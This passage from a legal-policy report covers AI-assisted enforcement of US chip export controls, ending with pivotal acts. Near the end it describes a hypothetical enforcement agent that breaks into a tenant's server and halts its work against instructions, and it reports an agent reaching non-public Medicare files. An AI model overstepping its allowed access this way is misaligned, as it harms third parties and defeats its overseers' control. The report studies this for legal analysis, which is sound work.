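A new statute could settle BIS's authority over future rentals. It probably would not settle disputes about earlier ones, because courts presume new laws do not apply to past conduct and the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment. If the bills fail, BIS's critics will cite the failure as evidence that the agency lacks this authority, but courts give such evidence little weight because Congress may reject a bill for many reasons.

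Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, requires government restrictions on the lawful private use of computing resources to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Other states have considered similar bills. Such a law could help a company challenge a state or local limit on data centres, but it cannot stop BIS from enforcing a valid federal rule, because federal law overrides state law. It also protects only lawful uses, so it would not cover an unlicensed rental to a restricted company if the federal rule requiring the licence is valid.

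### Whether an official may leave the decision to software

Suppose BIS does have authority over the Malaysian rental. Congress gave the power over exports to the president and the Secretary of Commerce, who pass it down to officials. American courts usually presume that an official may delegate a decision to a subordinate, but they do not presume this for outsiders, as a federal appeals court held in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). An AI system is neither a subordinate official nor an outside body, and courts have not settled how these principles apply to it.

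Officials may use other people's work. According to WilmerHale, BIS's announcement said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, but BIS issued the rule and is responsible for it. An official can adopt an AI system's analysis in the same way, but there is a difficulty if no official considers the case.

The Constitution requires that people who exercise significant federal authority be properly appointed to office. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges could not make final decisions for the executive branch unless a senior official could review those decisions. Nobody can appoint an AI system to an office. If an AI system's findings barred chip shipments and no official could reverse those findings, a company could cite *Arthrex* to challenge the ban.

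The government's best reply is that officials make the decision when they write the rule, and the computer only applies it. *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) gives this some support. The Supreme Court let the Social Security agency decide disability claims with a grid, which showed whether jobs existed for someone of a given age, education, experience and physical ability. But a person still established those facts at a hearing. Software that multiplies the number of chips by their TPP ratings and compares the total with 12 million works much like the grid, but software that infers from company registers that the Singaporean tenant has a parent in Shenzhen is deciding a disputed fact, which the grid did not do.

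Similarly, Germany's administrative procedure law has since 2017 allowed fully automated decisions only if a specific law permits them and the authority has no discretion or judgement to exercise. An Australian court went further in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A taxpayer had received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel interest he owed. The court held by two to one that the letter was not a legal decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Australia's parliament has avoided that result in some fields with laws that treat a computer's decision as the minister's own, and a legislature could do the same for export controls.

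### Reasons and the right to be heard

Most federal agencies have to explain how the facts led to their decision, and the explanation has to be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason appeared contrived. AI systems make this duty harder to meet because a language model can write a plausible explanation for a score another program produced without describing what caused the score. An enforcer would do better to keep the underlying evidence, such as the shared director who links two firms, and have the official write reasons based on it.

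BIS has fewer duties of this kind because of the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, but it must still offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. Its regulations also require it to tell applicants why it intends to refuse a licence, as far as national security allows, and to give them 20 days to respond. BIS can act without a hearing to prevent an imminent violation, by issuing a temporary denial order that bars a company from dealing in American exports for up to 180 days. A senior official signs the order, and the company can appeal afterwards.

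Congress cannot exempt BIS from the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and a chance to respond. Foreign companies with no presence or property in the United States generally cannot invoke it, so it probably would not help the Malaysian operator. An American company that owned the same data centre could invoke it. WilmerHale notes that the remote-access rule has no exception for such companies.

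National security does not remove the right either. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company sell its wind farm projects in Oregon. The court held that the company should have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

Courts decide how much process a company is due by applying the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. In that case the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability payments before a hearing, partly because the decision relied on medical reports and he could get a full hearing later.

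AI-assisted enforcement, in which the system ranks suspects and an official decides, raises few difficulties under this test because an enquiry takes nothing from the company and an official examines the evidence before anyone imposes a sanction. The ranking can still prejudice the case if the official sees a high score and looks only for evidence that confirms it.

In AI-decided enforcement, the system's finding might immediately bar suppliers from shipping chips to the data centre. BIS would have to change its procedures first, because a committee of officials from several departments now votes on additions to the Entity List. A court would probably find that the company has little private interest in future purchases, since nobody has a constitutional right to an export licence. The risk of error would be high if the system acted on a single alarm, but an official could reduce it by spending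 a few hours checking the company's records. The government could justify acting before a review if the chips were about to leave port, but it would then owe the company a prompt one. Under *Ralls*, the government should show the company the unclassified records that the system matched as part of that review, even though smugglers could learn from them which links to hide.

### Disabling a chip automatically

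AI-executed enforcement puts most at stake when the system disables hardware on its own finding. Suppose the American owner of the data centre rents out its 1,000 disputed H100s for $2.50 an hour each:

Lost rent = 1,000 chips × 24 hours × $2.50 = $60,000 a day

A mistaken suspension that an official lifts after three days costs the owner $180,000. If the command disables the chips permanently, replacing them at about $30,000 each costs $30 million, more than 160 times as much. Neither figure includes what customers lose when their work stops.

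The Supreme Court has allowed the government to seize property before a hearing when the owner could otherwise move it out of reach. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Court upheld such a seizure of a yacht that police had linked to drugs. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Court required a hearing before the government seized a house, because a house cannot be moved and the government had milder ways to protect its interest.

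Chips can be moved out of the government's reach, which favours acting before a hearing, but this risk is smaller in a known data centre with a cooperative operator. The operator can suspend the tenant's account, which ends the prohibited use and leaves the chips intact, so disabling them would be hard to justify. The case for disabling chips is stronger if they are stolen and at an unknown address, with no operator to help. The government's interest would be strongest if a dangerous training run might finish before a judge could act. Courts have long accepted emergency action of this kind. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors destroy food they believed to be rotten and held that the owner could sue afterwards.

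BIS would also need statutory power to give the command. The Export Control Reform Act lets officials inspect, detain and seize controlled items, but it does not mention disabling a chip remotely. The government could argue that this is a form of seizure, but no court has accepted that argument, and express authorisation from Congress would be safer.

A statute could probably allow an AI system to suspend chips for a short time if an official had defined the emergency in advance, the system could restore the chips, and a person reviewed the case within hours. A permanent shutdown based only on the system's finding would probably fail the *Mathews* test, because even a brief human check could prevent a very large and irreversible loss.

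### Rules on governments' own use of AI

Federal agencies must also follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on matters such as civil rights, safety, critical infrastructure and high-value property. Agencies had a year to start testing these systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them, training the people who oversee them, and offering human review and appeals to those affected. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

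A program that disables data-centre chips would very likely be high-impact. A program that only ranks companies for an official to investigate might not be, but it would be if officials acted mainly on its ranking. The memorandum does not cover AI used in national security systems, which handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. It could therefore apply when BIS runs a program on customs data but not when BIS runs the same program on a classified network. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 set separate rules for national security systems. These documents direct agencies, and a company generally cannot sue to enforce them.

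Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives individuals an enforceable right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A contract, explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards can create an exception. A data-centre company cannot invoke this right because it belongs only to individuals, but a researcher who loses a personal cloud account could.

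The EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that scores cloud customers for hidden Chinese ownership. If cloud providers almost always reject individuals with high scores, the scoring firm may be making the decision, even if an employee closes the account.

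Police and prosecutors come under a separate directive with a similar rule. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which concerned the screening of air passengers' data, the Court of Justice required a person to check every automatic match before the authorities acted against a passenger. Reviewers had rejected most earlier matches. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because a passenger could not effectively challenge a result that nobody could explain.

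Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. According to the Act's preamble, the ban does not cover software that uses suspicious transactions to assess companies for fraud, or known smuggling routes to help customs officers find illicit goods. The ban would therefore not cover a search for chip smugglers based on shipping records.

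Systems that police use to profile individuals or assess the reliability of evidence in criminal cases are "high-risk" under the Act. Their users will have to appoint competent overseers who can disregard the system's output or stop the system, and these duties are due to apply from 2 December 2027. The duties do not cover systems that customs authorities use for administrative proceedings, or systems used exclusively for national security. Most of the Act's protection would therefore begin when investigators moved from examining a company's shipments to investigating its directors.

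### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two governments have already automated accusations on a large scale, and both had to pay compensation. Neither system used modern AI. Both systems worked roughly as officials intended, but they applied a bad test and left the accused to correct any errors.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving welfare. It took the annual income recorded by the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose their job and correctly report no income while on benefits. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would infer 13 fortnights of undeclared earnings. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the records themselves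 or accept the debt.

The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, it conceded that her averaged debt had no legal basis. It later agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Members of an appeals tribunal had been ruling in individual cases since 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against them, but it kept using the method on everyone else. Unless an agency has to correct its system when it loses an appeal, a right of appeal protects only the people who use it.

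Michigan's MiDAS system, introduced in October 2013, looked for fraud in unemployment claims. When records conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the system could determine that they had committed fraud. The state then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and could take the money from the claimant's wages and tax refunds.

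The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years:

| How the state made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. The findings that involved an employee were more accurate than those that didn't, although the cases may have differed in other ways. Nearly half of the findings that involved an employee were still wrong, so involving one did not make a finding reliable.

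The remote-access rule's presumption of knowledge also treats silence as evidence. This is fairer than MiDAS because suppliers of AI chips have lawyers and can clear the matter up before they ship anything. An automated version would be more like MiDAS if it sent questions to an old address and barred shipments when nobody replied.

A reviewer can correct an AI system only with enough time, access to the underlying evidence and the authority to disagree. An agency can check whether reviewers are correcting the system by comparing the share of alarms they confirm with the share that tests show to be correct. If only 16 per cent of single alarms are correct and officials confirm 90 per cent of all single alarms, most of the companies they find in breach are innocent. The agency could also include test cases whose answers it already knows among the real ones, and suspend automatic measures if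 reviewers start to confirm false alarms.

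## Enforcement across borders

Suppose BIS has proved that the Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a company with a Shenzhen parent, and an American court has upheld the finding. The chips are still in Malaysia, where American officials have no powers of their own, so what they can do next depends on international law and the Malaysian government.

### Making rules and enforcing them

International law gives states more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. The leading case is *Lotus* (1927). A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch when the steamer reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey had not broken international law, because states have wide discretion to apply their laws to events outside their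 territory. But the Court also held that, unless a rule of international law permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State", so Turkey could not have sent police to France to arrest the officer.

Most governments now expect some link between a state and the foreign conduct it regulates, such as the nationality of the people involved or a threat to the state's security. American export controls also rely on the origin of the goods, a basis for jurisdiction that other countries have long disputed. In 1982 the Reagan administration barred European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and a Dutch court ordered an American firm's subsidiary to deliver its goods anyway. The administration lifted the ban within five months of imposing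 it.

The remote-access rule raises the same dispute. BIS presents it as a condition on exporting chips. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the rule, describes it in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* as a claim of authority over computing power located overseas. By his description, the United States is regulating a service that a Malaysian company provides in Malaysia, which has a weaker link to the United States than a chip export does.

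BIS can enforce the rule without leaving the United States. According to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, data centres that keep serving Chinese companies on a large scale without a licence after mid-February face restrictions on future exports. Prosecutors can also charge the operator's directors and arrest them if they travel to the United States. Anything done to the chips themselves is harder to justify, and the legal objections grow as the measures become more intrusive:

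| Measure | Legal position without the other state's consent | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite observation | Lawful | Very little |
| Conditions attached to a sale | Generally lawful | How far conditions can follow the goods |
| Compulsory location reports | Generally lawful if the seller or buyer makes them | Whether an agency may query the chip itself |
| Remote disabling of a chip | Probably a breach of sovereignty if a state orders it | How much loss of function is enough |
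| Entry into a foreign network | Unsettled | Whether entry without damage breaks any rule |
| Sabotage | Unlawful, and a use of force if it causes serious destruction | Where force begins |
| Armed attack | Unlawful except in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's authority | How early self-defence may begin |

### Observation, conditions and reports

No treaty forbids a state from photographing another from orbit, and the principles on remote sensing that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986 do not require the observed state's consent. Aircraft, however, need permission to enter a country's airspace. Using AI to search the images for data centres makes no legal difference, because the rules depend on where the camera is.

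A state can also attach conditions to what it sells, since it has no general duty to trade. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict export bans but make an exception for essential security interests. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, but the WTO had not ruled on it by 2025.

Location reports can be a condition of buying chips. Nvidia is an American company, so Congress can require it to collect the reports, and a buyer who objects can refuse the chips. But the host country can forbid the reports. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. An operator there might have to break either Chinese law or its contract with Nvidia.

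If an American agency queries a chip in Malaysia directly, it comes closer to exercising power in Malaysia. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another if someone with authority to disclose the data voluntarily agrees. The chip operator's agreement would therefore help, but the convention binds only its members, and they disagree about what else police may do across borders.

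### Disabling chips and entering networks

When a chip stops working because its licence has expired, it does so under terms the buyer accepted, but if BIS sends a command to disable a working chip in Malaysia, the command takes effect on Malaysian territory without Malaysia's consent. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber operations by a group of international lawyers, concluded that making equipment in another country stop working can violate that country's sovereignty, though the group could not agree on how serious the loss of function must be.

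Sending the command through Nvidia would not avoid the problem, because a state is responsible for what a company does on its instructions. The operator's agreement would not be enough either, since a private company cannot waive Malaysia's rights. But the operator can switch off its own machines. BIS could therefore make future exports conditional on the operator suspending the tenant, and would get the same result with far less legal risk.

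In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman objects that tracking and disabling chips would transfer enormous power to the United States. He compares the chips with the F-35 fighter, which has no kill switch but depends on maintenance, software updates and data that flow through the United States. A supplier can therefore exert much of this power without sending a command, for example by withholding updates. International law generally permits such a refusal to supply.

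States disagree most about entry into foreign networks. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. An American judge held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect those files. The ruling did not settle whether the FBI had violated Russia's rights, and Russia's security service opened a criminal case against an FBI agent.

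Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law contains no specific rule against entering foreign networks, beyond the ban on coercing a state in matters it may decide for itself. The Pentagon's chief lawyer said similarly in 2020 that operations on foreign computers do not automatically break international law. France says that a cyberattack on French systems by another state violates its sovereignty, and the African Union said in 2024 that any unauthorised access does. If an American AI agent copied a tenant's logs from a foreign network without damaging anything, the copying would probably be lawful under the British position but not under the African Union's.

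An agent following a customer's traffic could easily cross a border by accident, because a cloud account in Virginia may store its files in Johor Bahru. The separate software that limits the agent's access should check where a server is before letting the agent in, and deny access if it cannot determine the location.

### Countermeasures and necessity

A state that breaks a rule may have a legal excuse. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main excuses in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of the law.

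A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's unlawful act. It must aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, and it must be proportionate and as reversible as possible. The injured state must usually first ask the other to stop and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Temporarily disabling chips fits these conditions better than destroying them.

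In the Malaysian case, the operator may have broken an American rule, but Malaysia has no international duty to enforce American export controls, so the United States has no wrongful act by Malaysia to respond to. A treaty in which Malaysia promised to prevent such rentals would create such a duty.

A state may invoke necessity to excuse breaking a rule even if no other state has wronged it first. Breaking the rule must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously impair another state's essential interests. A state that contributed to the peril cannot invoke necessity. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that environmental dangers justified abandoning a joint dam project, partly because the dangers were uncertain.

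An unlicensed rental falls far short of a grave and imminent peril. The last days of a training run likely to produce a catastrophic model might qualify, but the state would need strong evidence. In the earlier example of 10,000 data centres, a single alarm was correct only 16 per cent of the time. A government would also struggle to argue that it had not contributed to the danger if its own companies were racing to train similar models. Neither excuse would allow a state to use armed force.

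### Sabotage and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can authorise force in other cases. Training a model is not an armed attack, so a state that bombed a data centre without the Council's authorisation would have to claim self-defence against an attack that had not yet happened.

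Some governments accept such a claim when an attack is imminent. They usually cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster. After British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837, he wrote that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Far fewer governments accept preventive force against a danger that may develop later.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons and that bombing it once it was running would spread radioactive material. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It noted that Iraq had accepted international inspections and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Supporters say the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, while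 critics say it encouraged Iraq to expand a secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Either way, the Council's condemnation makes the raid a poor legal precedent for attacking a data centre that might produce a dangerous model.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Journalists attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) reports that its legal experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it amounted to an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right of self-defence.

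Stuxnet shows that software can do physical damage across a border, but it is little evidence of what the law permits. States create customary law by acting in ways they claim are lawful, and no state made that claim about Stuxnet. Stuxnet also shows how hard such software is to confine. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 40 per cent of them outside Iran. Most escaped damage because the program attacked only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. An AI agent that chose its own targets might not be limited so narrowly.

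### How other countries have responded

China objects to both chip tracking and the controls that tracking would enforce. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals to track chips. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20, which gives some support to manufacturers' fear that tracking would reduce their sales.

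After BIS announced the remote-access rule, China's foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry threatened "countermeasures" (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). Governments often use that word for any retaliation, and China would need no legal excuse if it merely withheld goods it had no duty to sell.

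China has much to lose if the rule works. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an Institute for Progress forecast that, without the rule, nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would have come from overseas rentals by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggling. Although China objects to long-arm jurisdiction, in October 2025 it announced its own licensing requirement for some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value. It suspended the requirement the next month.

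Singapore offers the United States limited help in enforcing its export controls. According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use the country to evade them. Ang (2026) quotes a similar government statement in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Wong also offered to help American officials make checks, as Singapore did when they inspected Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore investigated the company itself for possible false declarations, an offence under Singaporean law. This cooperation gives the United States access to evidence without requiring Singapore to adopt American export controls.

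Singapore's enforcement is limited because most advanced chips sold through the country never enter it. HeadTopics reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Singaporean officials can examine the seller's invoices, but someone else has to inspect the machines.

Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply with the new American restrictions. Malaysia had already begun requiring permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips in July 2025. This requirement gives Malaysian officials their own grounds to stop smugglers, but it does not cover renting chips that stay in the country.

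Europe's concern is its dependence on foreign chips. Kellerman cites a forecast that the EU will make only 11.7 per cent of the world's chips by 2030, against a target of 20 per cent. The EU has some leverage because ASML is Dutch, but it could not quickly replace American AI chips if the US government disabled them or cut off the supply.

### What inspectors can do by agreement

Consent removes most of the legal difficulties. A state can let foreign inspectors in, accept sensors in its data centres or agree in advance that another party may suspend its chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification would require some participation by the countries it covers.

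States have consented to intrusive nuclear inspections, but they can easily withdraw that consent. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of certain missile factories for 13 years and, in some cases, X-ray vehicles that left. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide. But when it demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea in 1993, the country refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA could only refer the matter to the Security Council.

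The Chemical Weapons Convention makes refusal harder. When a member demands a challenge inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected state can cover equipment and limit access to protect secrets, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. The power to demand inspections deters violations only if members think another member might use it, and none did in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared exposing their intelligence sources or facing retaliatory inspections of their own sites.

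An AI treaty could work without accounting for every chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an agreement under which states report the location and identity of their advanced AI chips. Inspectors would check that not many chips were at undeclared sites or lacked required features. How many would be too many depends on the treaty's limit on training.

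### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, contains a complete draft treaty. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The Malaysian operator's 4,000 chips are 250 times that limit.

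An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Inspectors would work at declared sites with cameras and power meters, and could re-run declared work. Once the technology existed, the council could also disable chips remotely if nobody could verify that their owner was complying. Because the parties would have agreed to these remote shutdowns, they would avoid the main legal objection to an American command sent to Malaysia.

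If one party suspected another of a violation, the accused party would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council could then order a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. It could respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, taking away hardware or calling for sanctions.

Training can be faster than this procedure. On the assumptions used earlier, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but 75,000 would take about nine hours. Inspectors already at a declared site could stop such a run, but a run at an undeclared site could finish before the suspect had acknowledged the complaint.

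A larger problem is that the draft requires the council to agree by consensus before a challenge inspection can start, which reverses the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself, and the inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors. Both governments could still use their own intelligence services, and the draft forbids them to obstruct each other's satellites and similar means of observation.

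Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, if it has credible evidence that a state or company, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence. The action must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort. The party must publish its reasons and stop when the danger ends. It does not need the council's permission, and if the council reviews the action by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves.

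The draft also assumes that anyone who trains above the limit without authorisation aims to build superintelligence. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. A company could therefore meet the test of intent by training an ordinary model, and only the requirements of necessity and proportionality would protect it from an attack.

The researchers base Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may justify acting first. They cite Stuxnet and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents, though they acknowledge that precedent shows only that states can do something, not that it will work. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after those strikes, which shows that force can end the access that verification depends on.

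A treaty also cannot bind states that have not joined it, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Members might consent in advance to intervention, as African Union members have done for genocide and other grave crimes, but lawyers dispute whether such consent remains valid if the government objects at the time. The draft treaty would still allow Protective Actions against a state that has withdrawn after the required 12 months' notice. Because that state would no longer consent, the attacker would have to rely on self-defence or Security Council authorisation.

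Published criticism has focused on the case for any treaty at all. The draft treaty starts from the warning about extinction in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues much more fully that superintelligence would be catastrophic than that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, or that governments must adopt one now. The researchers who drafted the treaty list several drawbacks, including the end of the American lead in AI, possible leaks of secrets and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

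### What the United States and China have agreed

The agreement the two governments announced in September 2026 is much more modest. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions. In each, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither passage mentions inspections, limits on training or any way to check what the other side reports.

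Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States also expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The first dialogue had not yet taken place when BIS issued the remote-access rule, and The Straits Times suggested that the dispute over chips might affect the talks.

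In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that before an incident channel could work, both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow. The channel could still help with enforcement, because a government whose AI agent had accidentally entered the other's systems could quickly explain that this was not an attack.

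### When a state's AI system exceeds its instructions

Suppose BIS permits an AI agent to read the Malaysian operator's rental records, with the consent of Malaysia and the operator. The agent instead breaks into the tenant's server and shuts down its work, which BIS never told it to do.

The United States would very probably still be responsible. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state is responsible for its officials' acts even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An AI agent is not an official, and no international court has decided such a case. But officials chose to use the agent as a tool, and if states were not responsible for such tools, they could avoid responsibility by giving software the tasks most likely to go wrong. The articles excuse acts caused by an irresistible or unforeseen event, but not if the state accepted the risk. After the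 incidents of 2026, a government would struggle to argue that this event was unforeseen.

The state's responsibility is less certain when a company runs the agent. If American law had given the company public powers of enforcement, its actions in that role would count as the state's, even if it exceeded those powers. If the company was only a contractor, the state would be responsible for the actions that the state instructed or controlled. According to the commission's commentary, a state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. A government could exploit this gap by hiring a firm to run its enforcement agents, so a treaty on AI enforcement should make states responsible for their contractors' systems too.

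A government is not normally responsible for what a company does on its own behalf. When OpenAI's agent reached non-public files on the Australian Medicare portal, the United States had not itself broken into an Australian system. However, the International Court of Justice held in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. A government that knew a company's agents were repeatedly entering foreign systems and did nothing might breach that duty.

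A state responsible for an unlawful act has to stop it and repair the harm, which for the tenant would include the value of its lost work. In practice, governments often pay without admitting that they broke the law. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had chosen the wrong building because of outdated maps and faulty databases. It later paid $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries and $28 million for damage to the embassy. China never accepted the explanation. Tamper-proof logs from an enforcement agent could help a government prove that it had made a similar mistake.

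## When enforcement becomes drastic unilateral intervention

An American command that disabled 1,000 chips in Malaysia would probably break international law, but the rest of the world would keep training AI models. Some writers on AI risk have considered a much larger measure, called a pivotal act, in which whoever first controls a very capable AI system uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Several of them have noticed that AI enforcement strong enough to stop all dangerous projects would look much like a pivotal act.

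### What a pivotal act is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularized the term "pivotal act". The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work to which he was a main contributor, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is deliberately strict so that researchers can't apply the term to every useful project. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, some good and some fatal. A card that raises the share of good aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal, but one that slows the dealing by 1 per cent is not.

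This definition does not mention force, secrecy or who acts. Arbital's examples include greatly improving human intelligence and running copies of researchers' minds at high speed, neither of which coerces anyone. Only one example, preventing all hostile superintelligences from coming into existence, resembles enforcement. Arbital lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

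Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses the term more narrowly, for an act that stops other people from building an AI that destroys the world. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His argument has four steps:

1. If the leading developers hold back, they only gain time, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He supposes that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to.
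2. Building a weak, safe AI does not help, because someone else will build a strong, unsafe one.
3. The first developers to control a powerful AI must therefore use it to do something large enough to stop the rest.
4. No AI weak enough to be harmless could do this.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", a family of processors that includes most AI chips. Microscopic machines would find and destroy these processors worldwide. He does not advocate this, and calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power a real pivotal act would need. He uses the example to test proposals for controlling AI. If a method could not safely control a system capable of destroying every GPU, he doubts that it could control one capable of stopping other developers.

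### Authority and severity

Two questions often become confused in arguments about pivotal acts. One is who authorised the action, and the other is how much harm it does and whether anyone can undo it. The answers can vary independently:

| | Mild or easy to reverse | Severe or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **A law or agreement that binds the target permits it** | BIS uses AI to rank licence applications | States bomb a data centre with the UN Security Council's authority |
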